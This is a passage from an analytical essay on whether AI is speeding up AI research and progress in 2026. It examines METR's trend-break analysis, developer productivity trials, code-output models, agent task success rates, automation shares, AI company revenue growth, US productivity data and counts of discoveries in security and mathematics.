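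These answers make Tadepalli's assumption reasonable, but they are not measurements. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Research compute could have increased greatly within those totals, but they don't show whether it did, because they also include training and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their compute, and includes a first snapshot. A series of such figures from before and after October 2025 would show how much of Tadepalli's effect is real.

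Tadepalli and METR may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic moved more chips into research because AI had made those chips more useful there, it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra experiments without AI. METR could then still be right that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli's 44% is more relevant to whether AI could repeat the gain without more chips.

The objection matters more for Cotra's estimate of the labour uplift. If labour and compute are weighted equally and research compute stays on its old path, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 6.25 times the labour. If both inputs rise together, it takes only 2.5 times as much of each. A smaller uplift is easier to believe, but it also means that sustaining the pace depends on the supply of chips. That supply grows at a roughly steady rate, so the more the speed-up came from research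 compute, the harder it will be for Anthropic to accelerate again.

### Other lines through the same points

METR's chart compares a straight line before October 2025 with a steeper one after it. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw the chart in several ways. One version allows a jump when Mythos Preview appeared, because Anthropic's largest models had belonged to the Opus family until then. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. If the new slope begins ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the model, it is 1.69 times the old one.

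By this account, the old dispute about Mythos Preview had a mixed answer, because the model was a real jump and progress was also faster afterwards. Mowshowitz goes further. He thinks one could still argue from the public models alone that Mythos Preview was a single step and the pace had otherwise not changed, but that the unreleased models in METR's chart make this impossible. The unreleased models do contradict a jump with no change of slope, but they don't exclude dprkay's combination of a jump and faster progress. They also add less information than one would expect from how many there are. Two of them have the same dates as public models, and dprkay suspects that they are just different versions of the same underlying models.

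A jump this large is hard to reconcile with METR's statement that it saw no acceleration in training compute, because a much larger model would normally need much more of it. One explanation, dprkay suggests, is that Mythos Preview used as much compute as the trend predicted and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used much less. Some of the apparent jump would then come from comparing a full-sized model with smaller ones.

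The Opus models are improving by 34.8 points a year by dprkay's estimate, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. These trends cannot both continue for long, because the smaller Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos models. Anthropic may be using Mythos models to train the Opus models, which would let Opus catch up quickly for a time. In that case, an analyst who looked only at Opus would overestimate how fast Anthropic's best models were improving.

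dprkay thinks METR's doubling is probably right for the most recent months, but that the speed-up for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5. That would mean progress was still accelerating. The published estimates seem to fit this view. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5, and that a later estimate of about 1.7 came before METR's 1.9. But part of the increase came from adding unreleased models to the data, and all three figures fall within METR's interval. dprkay also warns that the error bars are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

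### One trend break or continuing acceleration

The table below compares three possibilities, each starting in October 2025 from the old pace of 15 points a year. In the first, Anthropic jumps 6 points once, after six months, and then returns to its old pace. That jump is about the size of the Mythos jump. In the second, the pace changes once, to 29 points a year. In the third, the pace rises steadily from 15, at a rate chosen so that the first year's total is also 29 points. Each entry is the number of points gained since October 2025.

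| Months | One jump, old pace | One trend break | Rising pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 14 | 15 | 11 |
| 9 | 17 | 22 | 19 |
| 12 | 21 | 29 | 29 |
| 15 | 25 | 36 | 41 |
| 18 | 29 | 44 | 54 |
| 24 | 36 | 58 | 86 |

After a year, the jump alone leaves the index 8 points short, which is why METR's data count against it. The other two possibilities never differ by more than 3.5 points during that year and meet at the end of it, while a single ECI score has a margin of error of about 3 points. Analysts can also bring the two curves closer by moving the date of the break or allowing a small jump. Even with four years of public scores, Epoch AI could not distinguish a sudden change of pace from several smoothly accelerating curves.

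The curves are easier to distinguish by their slopes. After a single break, the pace is the same in both halves of the year. In the example with a rising pace, the index gains 11 points in the first six months and 18 in the next six. But each slope depends on only a few models, and one unusually good model near the end of a period can change it by several points a year.

By April 2027, the scores predicted by the trend break and by the rising pace would differ by about 10 points, more than three times the error of a single score. If the index were still rising at 29 points a year, that would be strong evidence against the kind of compounding Cotra describes, at least so far. A steeper rise would not prove compounding, because a second trend break could also cause one, for example if Anthropic obtained far more research compute. If the companies agreed to slow down, as Amodei has urged, we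 couldn't infer the strength of the feedback loop from a flatter line.

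## How much AI speeds up real research and software work

METR inferred Anthropic's doubled pace mainly from the scores of finished models. Other evidence comes from measuring how fast people work with and without AI, how much code they write, and how many tasks AI agents finish alone. These measures rose quickly in 2026, but most rise faster than research progress. For example, when people write eight times as much code, research may move only 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast as before.

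### Trials with software developers

In METR's first trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools (METR, 2026). The developers listed tasks from their own projects between February and June 2025, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. Those tools are long out of date, so the result is now mainly a baseline.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

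| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The central estimates are that developers took about a fifth longer with AI in the first trial, and that AI saved returning developers nearly a fifth of their time in the second. But both results from the second trial are also consistent with AI making no difference.

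METR thinks the true gain was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

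Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to 1 hour and the other seven to 9.5 hours, saving about 30% of the total time. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%. This bias grows as AI improves and developers withhold more tasks, so a trial like this could show the same small gain every year while the true gain accelerated.

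*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalysed the data to allow for differences between tasks and developers. Even with values chosen to favour AI, the estimated speed-up was about 20%, well below what many users report. However, no reanalysis can recover data on tasks that developers never submitted.

The second trial also had trouble measuring time, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially but that this type of trial has become unreliable. One alternative is to assign each developer to work either with or without AI on every task, instead of assigning task by task. Developers could then no longer withhold particular tasks, but even fewer might agree to join.

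### What researchers believe about their own speed

Surveys are easier to run than trials, but people judge their own speed badly. The developers in the first trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them by about as much. They did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they couldn't compare the two times.

METR cited this problem when it criticized Anthropic's February staff survey. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as negative, which matters in a small sample.

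Nobody has shown that the bias in staff estimates is constant, and it could easily change as people gain experience with the tools or forget what working without them was like. A constant bias would do little to distort the trend. If staff always reported twice the true figure, a rise in their estimates from 2 to 4 would still mean that the benefit had doubled.

In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Taken literally, 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, which is equivalent to a 1.7-fold increase in staff. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

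The 1.7 counts people, whereas the 12 is meant to describe how much faster each person works, which is worth more than the same increase in headcount. Even so, it is hard to believe that both are accurate unless Anthropic's agents are far more useful than OpenAI's. The trade-off question is better because respondents have to picture losing colleagues, but no manager actually had to make the trade.

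### From eight times the code to faster research

Kwa started from a number that does not depend on anyone's opinion, the eightfold rise since 2021–2024 in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge each day. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa used a standard economic formula to convert code into research output:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

The exponents rest on the assumption that researchers spent half their time coding before AI arrived and the other half on work such as thinking, writing and discussing results. If the amount of code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

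The formula also assumes that code can partly replace other work. Kwa therefore tried different values of σ, which here measures how easily one can replace the other. The table gives the solutions to Kwa's equations for three values of σ.

| σ | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
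| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The last column hardly changes with σ because two effects nearly cancel. When σ is low, extra code is of little use on its own, so researchers spend less time coding and more on other work. They could produce eight times the code in less time only if AI had made coding enormously faster. When σ is high, researchers spend most of the day coding, so part of the eightfold increase comes from the extra time they spend on it.

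The calculation is much more sensitive to the value of a line of code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.8 or so times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. People also ask agents for code they would not have written by hand, such as an extra chart or an elaborate test. The next table shows how these corrections affect the pace of software progress, using Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour and assuming no extra computing power for experiments.

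| Assumption about the new code | Useful code | Research output per person | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| As useful per line as the old code | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.8 times as long for the same result | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Also, half of it adds almost nothing | 2.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |

Kwa's central estimate for the gain in research output is about 2.5-fold, and he considers a figure below 2 unlikely. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought that modest amounts of padding and low-value code could reduce the real increase in code to about 2.5-fold, which would make the gain in research output only 1.6-fold. Anthropic could settle much of this disagreement by having an AI strip the useless lines from samples of old and new code and comparing what remains.

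Padding can explain little of the recent growth in code per person because, as Kwa points out, AI already wrote most of the code in the last quarter of 2025. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in that quarter, 5.8 times in the next and 8 times in the one after. By the simple formula, research output per person rose from 1.6 to 2.4 to 2.8 times the old level over the same period. The second increase was half the size of the first, so the figures don't show compounding, though three quarters are too few to establish a slowdown.

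OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), first published in September, reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. But the company's computing power had also grown considerably, so researchers might have run more experiments even without better agents.

### How often agents finish research tasks at OpenAI

The success rate on real tasks tracks research progress more closely than a count of lines of code. OpenAI groups the tasks its researchers give to agents by the estimated time a human would need. An AI classifier then judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out cases with uncertain outcomes.

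The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) updated the figures to October. The Rundown AI reports the share of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's logistic formula can convert these rates into rough time horizons if we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. The same four numbers therefore imply either fast exponential growth or almost none, depending on the success rate chosen. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group. Two dates are too few to tell whether growth in either horizon is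 speeding up.

Changes in the mix of tasks can also move the success rate, even if the agents don't improve. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of these coding tasks and training-run checks, the overall success rate would be 52%. If four-fifths of the tasks were checks, it would be 68%. OpenAI saw a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor runs between January and August.

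The success rate can also understate improvement, because researchers delegate harder work as they come to trust agents. A rising rate doesn't show how much human help agents needed earlier in the year, either. In the September edition, which also counted successes with human help, more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks from the previous six months had needed at least one intervention.

Agent activity has grown faster than success. In mid-August, agents across OpenAI's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher. Time spent on failed tasks counts as much as time spent on successful ones, so these figures don't measure how much the agents accomplished.

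There is less evidence about AI's contribution to research ideas. High-level planning still accounted for a tiny part of agents' output in August. In interviews for the November edition, researchers complained about agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas they discussed from the work on GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining. One example does not establish a trend, but this one concerns the part of research that has been hardest to automate.

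### Naam's comparison with benchmark forecasts

Naam used OpenAI's and Google's internal data to test forecasts based on METR's time horizons. He converted models' ECI scores into the horizons METR's trend would imply. At 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios for the original *AI 2027* scenario were even higher, at 111 and 114.

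Naam made a second comparison, using the best public model of 1 September instead of each company's own. The implied horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios put the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's is close to the 16 minutes in the rough calculation above.

One of Naam's three objections to the comparison is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This could partly explain the ratios of 133 and 177, because the leading public model on 1 September was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It does not explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare like with like.

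Another objection is that the ECI may be the wrong index to convert. Using METR's own measurements instead shrinks the larger gap but doesn't close it. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. If the leading horizon doubled every 3.6 months from then, it would have been about 5 hours in September 2026. That is far below the 26.7 hours implied by the ECI, but still 25 times OpenAI's internal figure.

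The objection about impossible tasks is the strongest. METR chose tasks that people can complete, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that lies in someone else's system, or to pursue an idea that will never work. Including such requests shortens an 80% horizon far more than a 50% horizon. The table shows the effect of adding impossible tasks for an AI that has a 50% horizon of 1 hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes on possible ones.

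| Share of impossible tasks | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 10% | 46 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 15% | 40 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 20% | 33 minutes | None |

If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect AI cannot score above 80%. In this example, it would be enough for 19% of the tasks to be impossible to produce a 33-fold gap. The objection makes the size of Naam's ratios hard to interpret, but it does not refute him, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the real share.

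Familiarity with the code could explain much of the rest of the gap. METR measures how long skilled newcomers take, which can be 5 to 18 times as long as experienced staff. If OpenAI's estimates of human time refer to its own researchers, who already know the systems, a 33-fold gap shrinks to 2- to 7-fold.

Naam is still right that a 26-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean an AI can take over days of real research unsupervised. He also concludes that real ability is growing much more slowly than the benchmarks imply, but the support for this is weaker. If their effects stayed constant, impossible tasks and familiarity would shorten every horizon by a similar factor without changing the measured growth rate, but their effects probably vary. In the example above, a rise in the share of impossible tasks from 15% to 17% would nearly halve the 80% horizon. The slow growth Naam found in OpenAI's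 80% horizon between June and October may therefore reflect either slow progress or only slightly more ambitious requests. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to such changes, and by the rough calculation it doubled every five months.

### When automated tasks add up to faster progress

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research and development AI performs, and divides the work into levels of automation. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad request, with a human supervising. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take a human, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

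Growth from 1% to 26% in six months is a doubling every 1.3 months, far faster than any trend in capability. But a share cannot exceed 100%, so this one can double fewer than two more times. The threshold also makes the change look larger than it is. If Claude used to do 45% of a typical task and now does 55%, that task is counted as Claude's instead of a human's, even though Claude does only slightly more of the work.

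Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argues that automating tasks does not make progress faster. Arithmetic supports part of this argument. If the 26% of the work that Claude now leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would take 74% of the old time, so it would go at most 1.35 times as fast. OpenAI similarly says of its own data that the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

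By the same arithmetic, the argument weakens as automation spreads. Raising the automated share of the work from 50% to 60% increases the maximum speed-up from 2 to 2.5 times, while raising it from 80% to 90% increases the maximum from 5 to 10 times. Steady growth in the automated share could therefore make research accelerate, at least until experiments became the limit. The 26% also excludes Claude's help with work that people still lead. That help could be how Anthropic reached a speed-up near METR's estimate of 1.9, but the 26% figure alone is not enough to confirm this.

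Google DeepMind's data fit Narayanan's view better. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although the company had automated some parts of the work. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the new model scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and its own greater investment.

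Google's public statements have been less consistent. In September, Google cited its quick releases of small Flash models as a sign that it was at the forefront of recursive self-improvement, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Frequent releases are weak evidence of this, because a company can divide the same progress into more models. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains in an interview published on 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

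Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October finding could both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, Google may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. AI would then be a major factor in Google's gains even if progress weren't accelerating. The benefit from AI may also have grown in the weeks between the two statements. For now, the October finding deserves more weight because Google based it on an index of its models' capabilities, while the interview included no comparable measurement.

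## Growth in users, revenue, productivity and discoveries

Most people notice AI progress through the products they use or through what others achieve with them. In 2026 these signs of progress diverged. Revenue growth at the leading companies sped up and then slowed, AI barely affected American productivity, and AI made discoveries in mathematics and software security far faster than people had.

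### Why use follows its own curve

Adoption usually follows an S-curve. Growth is nearly exponential at first, as new users show the product to others, and slows once most people who want the product have it. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so three more doublings would exceed the world's population.

Use of AI can also jump while capability rises steadily. Suppose a task takes 2 hours by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes 1 hour. If the agent fails, the person still has to do the task. With a success rate of p, the agent saves an average of 2p − 1 hours. The user loses an average of 12 minutes per task at a 40% success rate and gains 12 minutes at 60%, so this modest improvement is enough to make the agent worth using. People who can check the work faster reach this point earlier, which spreads the jump into an S-curve.

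Companies also have to reorganize their work. A company gains little from writing code twice as fast if review and approval take as long as before. American factories had electric motors from the 1880s, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt the factories around the motors.

ChatGPT's audience has grown in bursts. OpenAI wanted to reach 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but got there about seven months late, according to Hess (2026), *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*. Weekly users rose from about 900 million in February 2026 to 1 billion in July, a pace of roughly 30% a year. They then rose by 200 million in two months, according to an interview with an OpenAI product lead relayed in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). At that pace, the number of users would triple in a year. The surge came at about the time of GPT-6 Astra's release, but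 OpenAI also improved features such as voice conversation.

The surge had ended by early December, when ChatGPT still had just over 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's. More than 100 million of these users now pay, up from about 59 million individual and business customers in February. Paying users grew about 1.7-fold while total users grew 1.3-fold.

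### Revenue sped up, then slowed

Companies usually report annualized revenue, or run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Todd calculated the combined growth of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google because its AI revenue is hard to separate from its other revenue. The table adds two later estimates, for OpenAI and Anthropic only.

| Period | Combined growth per year |
|---|---|
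| 2024 | 3.2-fold |
| 2025 | 4.7-fold |
| First months of 2026 | 8-fold |
| End of 2025 to autumn 2026 | 6.1-fold |
| Second to third quarter of 2026 | 4.7-fold |

The combined annual revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI grew from about $29 billion to about $131 billion in the first ten months of 2026, which is equivalent to growing 6.1-fold in a year. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion, according to Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI's was about $20 billion, since PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) describes the August figure as roughly double that. By the end of October, Anthropic had reached $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and OpenAI was at about $50 billion.

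The last row uses actual quarterly revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, to $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, which cites the company's share prospectus. OpenAI's rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Their combined revenue grew about 47% in three months, equivalent to 4.7-fold a year, the same rate as in 2025.

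That is close to the 4.6-fold growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents over the year to autumn 2026. The match may be a coincidence, but companies cannot sell more work than their chips can do. In the spring, Todd doubted that there was enough computing power for Anthropic to keep up its early pace.

A wider group of companies shows no clear acceleration either. Thirty-four AI start-ups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had a combined revenue run rate of nearly $80 billion in mid-2026, up 112% in six months, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*. At that pace, the run rate would grow 4.5-fold in a year.

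The totals are less reliable than the growth rates. When a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's $50 billion would be about $70 billion, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). Outside estimates can also be too high. In late July, Axios (2026) relayed a combined estimate of $120 billion, about 60% of it ($72 billion) from Anthropic, but Anthropic was earning only around $65 billion in September, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

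### How a total can accelerate when no company does

Part of the increase from 3.2 to 8 is arithmetic. If two companies start with equal revenue, and one grows 3.5-fold a year while the other grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 6.75-fold in the first year and about 8.3-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total.

| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth of the total | Faster company's share |
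|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | 50% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 6.75-fold | 74% |
| 2 | 12.25 | 100 | 112.25 | 8.3-fold | 89% |
| 3 | 42.9 | 1,000 | 1,042.9 | 9.3-fold | 96% |

The total grows faster every year although neither company has accelerated. If s is the faster company's share at the start of a year, then

growth of the total = 10 × s + 3.5 × (1 − s)

As s rises towards 1, growth of the total approaches 10 but never exceeds it. On a logarithmic plot, the total curves upward for a few years and then becomes straight. An analyst who saw only the total might mistake the curve for evidence of a feedback loop.

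Since each passed $1 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic has grown about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3.4-fold, Epoch AI estimated in early 2026. If both had always grown at exactly those rates and had reached their actual run rates at the end of 2025, their combined revenue would have grown 3.7-fold in 2024, 4.3-fold in 2025 and 5.4-fold in 2026. The actual figures are 3.2, 4.7 and, so far, 6.1. Anthropic's rising share of the total therefore explains somewhat more than half of the increase in the combined growth rate.

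OpenAI's revenue grew exponentially at a steady rate for nearly three years. Its run rate rose from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025, or 3.2-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025). It then grew about 3.5-fold a year until September 2026, when growth stopped, at least for a while. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November and that results for the quarter were nearly 20% below the company's own projections.

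Anthropic's revenue growth did accelerate for a time. Revenue roughly tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annual pace of 81-fold, which Todd thinks is probably the fastest ever for a company of that size. Patience attributes the growth mainly to business customers and Claude Code, the company's programming agent. This fits a product that had just become worth using for many customers better than it fits a feedback loop, since the growth rate fell again within months while Anthropic's models kept improving.

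Anthropic's growth slowed to OpenAI's pace in the third quarter, as Todd had warned it might. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its growth will slow from its past pace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026).

Revenue understates the growth in use when prices fall. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, its revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%, which would still have been a slowdown.

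### Output per hour

If AI were already transforming ordinary work, workers should be producing more per hour. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range for the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). Todd likewise finds no large effect of AI on output or employment yet.

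Slow adoption can explain much of this. According to a figure Todd cites, about 5.7% of work tasks were AI-assisted at the end of 2025. If AI cut the time for those tasks by 30%, it would have raised output per hour by about 1.7%. That is less than 0.6 percentage points a year over the three years since ChatGPT's release, which normal swings in productivity could easily hide.

The industry's size also matters, because a business can grow sixfold a year and still be too small to notice in national statistics. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose by about $100 billion in ten months. The American economy produces more than $30 trillion a year, so even if every customer were American, the increase would be about a third of 1% of that.

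This excuse will not hold for long if growth continues. After two more years of sixfold growth, the two companies' revenue would be about $4.7 trillion, or around 15% of American output, which would be too large for any statistical agency to miss. So either productivity will rise visibly within a few years, or revenue growth will slow.

Lags also cannot explain the shortfall from every optimistic estimate. If the share of AI-assisted tasks had doubled during 2026 and each such task had taken 30% less time, output per hour would have grown by another 1.7 percentage points that year. Growth of 2.1%, at the low end of the recent range, makes such a gain unlikely unless the rest of the economy did unusually badly. More likely, AI spread more slowly, saved less time, or saved time that workers did not use to produce more.

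Official statistics also miss some benefits, such as free use of a chatbot. But if they miss the same share of output every year, they understate output and still measure its growth rate correctly. For the statistics to miss an acceleration of one percentage point, the uncounted benefits would have to grow by more than $300 billion every year, which is over twice what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn in a year. This is possible, because people often value a product at far more than its price, but nobody has shown that it is happening.

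Weak productivity growth is therefore decent evidence that AI had not accelerated the whole economy by autumn 2026. Like Nordhaus's tests for a singularity, it provides little evidence about the few companies that do AI research.

### METR's study of discoveries

Discoveries might show AI's effects sooner, since a new proof or newly found software flaw counts without anyone having to reorganize a workplace. In April 2025, Dwarkesh Patel wrote that, as far as he knew, language models had not made a single discovery despite having memorized nearly every known fact.

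Sixteen months later, Cunningham and Rush (2026), two researchers at METR, checked whether the rate of discovery in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms had changed around January 2026. For their paper, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, they had AI agents collect every public record of discoveries they could find in these fields. They counted all discoveries, whoever made them, because AI can help people without getting credit. The study covers only public results, so it would miss discoveries that AI companies keep secret.

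Cybersecurity changed most sharply. The table gives the number of security vulnerabilities that four sources disclosed. cURL is a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL is an encryption library.

| Source | All of 2025 | 2026 | Pace relative to 2025 | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
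| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1% |

More searching might turn up less serious flaws. Disclosures generally grew more slowly in the more severe categories, though they still accelerated there. cURL was an exception, as the share of its flaws with the lowest severity rating fell from 78% to 61%. The number of recorded flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10%. Attacks often come months after disclosure, so that gap may close.

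Cunningham and Rush concluded that mathematical discovery had probably accelerated, but that it was hard to judge by how much. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more knowledge. Old lists of open problems are a better measure because nobody can add easy problems to them later. Between 2019 and 2025, mathematicians solved just under two problems a year from Ben Green's list of 100. In 2026, mathematicians and AI solved two more problems and half of another.

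The largest such list, of problems posed by Paul Erdős, is the hardest to use because its dates are often when someone updated a web page, which can be years after the problem was solved. Cunningham and Rush instead used the year of the cited paper and found accelerations in 2024 and 2026. AI clearly contributed to the one in 2026, but they could not explain the one in 2024.

Progress in algorithms showed no clear acceleration in any of seven data series. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no recent change of pace. Each yearly version of Gurobi, a program for planning problems such as scheduling, was between 0.6% and 13.1% faster than the last. AI set the latest accepted record in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, cutting the time by about 23%, but people had made gains of that size before.

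Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling because in January another team had improved the best known results on all five optimization problems it tried, using a simple model and very little computing power. Cunningham and Rush suggest several reasons why AI might speed up some fields and not others. Companies have spent heavily on finding security flaws, and Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million of free computing for this. Some problems may be harder for AI than others, some records are poor, and companies may keep their best algorithms secret.

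### Discoveries since August

The count of vulnerabilities has risen faster still. By early August, the main American database had recorded as many flaws in 2026 as in all of 2025. By mid-November the total was above 100,000, more than twice the 2025 total, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Matching the 2025 total took about seven months, and adding that many again took little more than three. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). It had averaged about 260 a month from January to early August.

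The change in mathematics was even more striking. In 1998 the mathematician Stephen Smale listed eighteen problems for the next century. People solved four without AI over the following 28 years, and then AI helped solve four more in about five months. The first was the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim in algebra. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and the model Claude Fable found a counterexample to it by July. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations that describe fluid flow. The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, was solved in November, as was the problem of finding a fast general method for linear programming, which means finding the best plan under fixed limits.

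In theoretical computer science, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponentially longer as it gets bigger. Researchers had used it to argue that many other problems were hard, Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A month later OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many steps can separate two corners of a many-sided shape. Sophie Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that this and the linear programming result resolved the two big open problems in optimization.

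Several of these results concern how an algorithm's running time grows as problems become very large. A method with a better guarantee can still be slower than existing programs on problems of practical size, so these results don't necessarily contradict the August finding. The next yearly versions of Gurobi and Stockfish will provide the first evidence of whether those programs improve faster as a result.

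### Thresholds crossed or a rising rate?

Discoveries can surge even when AI's ability grows steadily. Suppose AI improves by the same amount every quarter, and the improvements bring 5, 60, 200, 60 and 5 open problems within reach. The number of solutions per quarter rises 12-fold between the first quarter and the second, then falls back to 5 by the fifth. The count mainly reflects how many problems there are at each level of difficulty. Percentage growth is also misleading at the start, because AI began with zero solutions.

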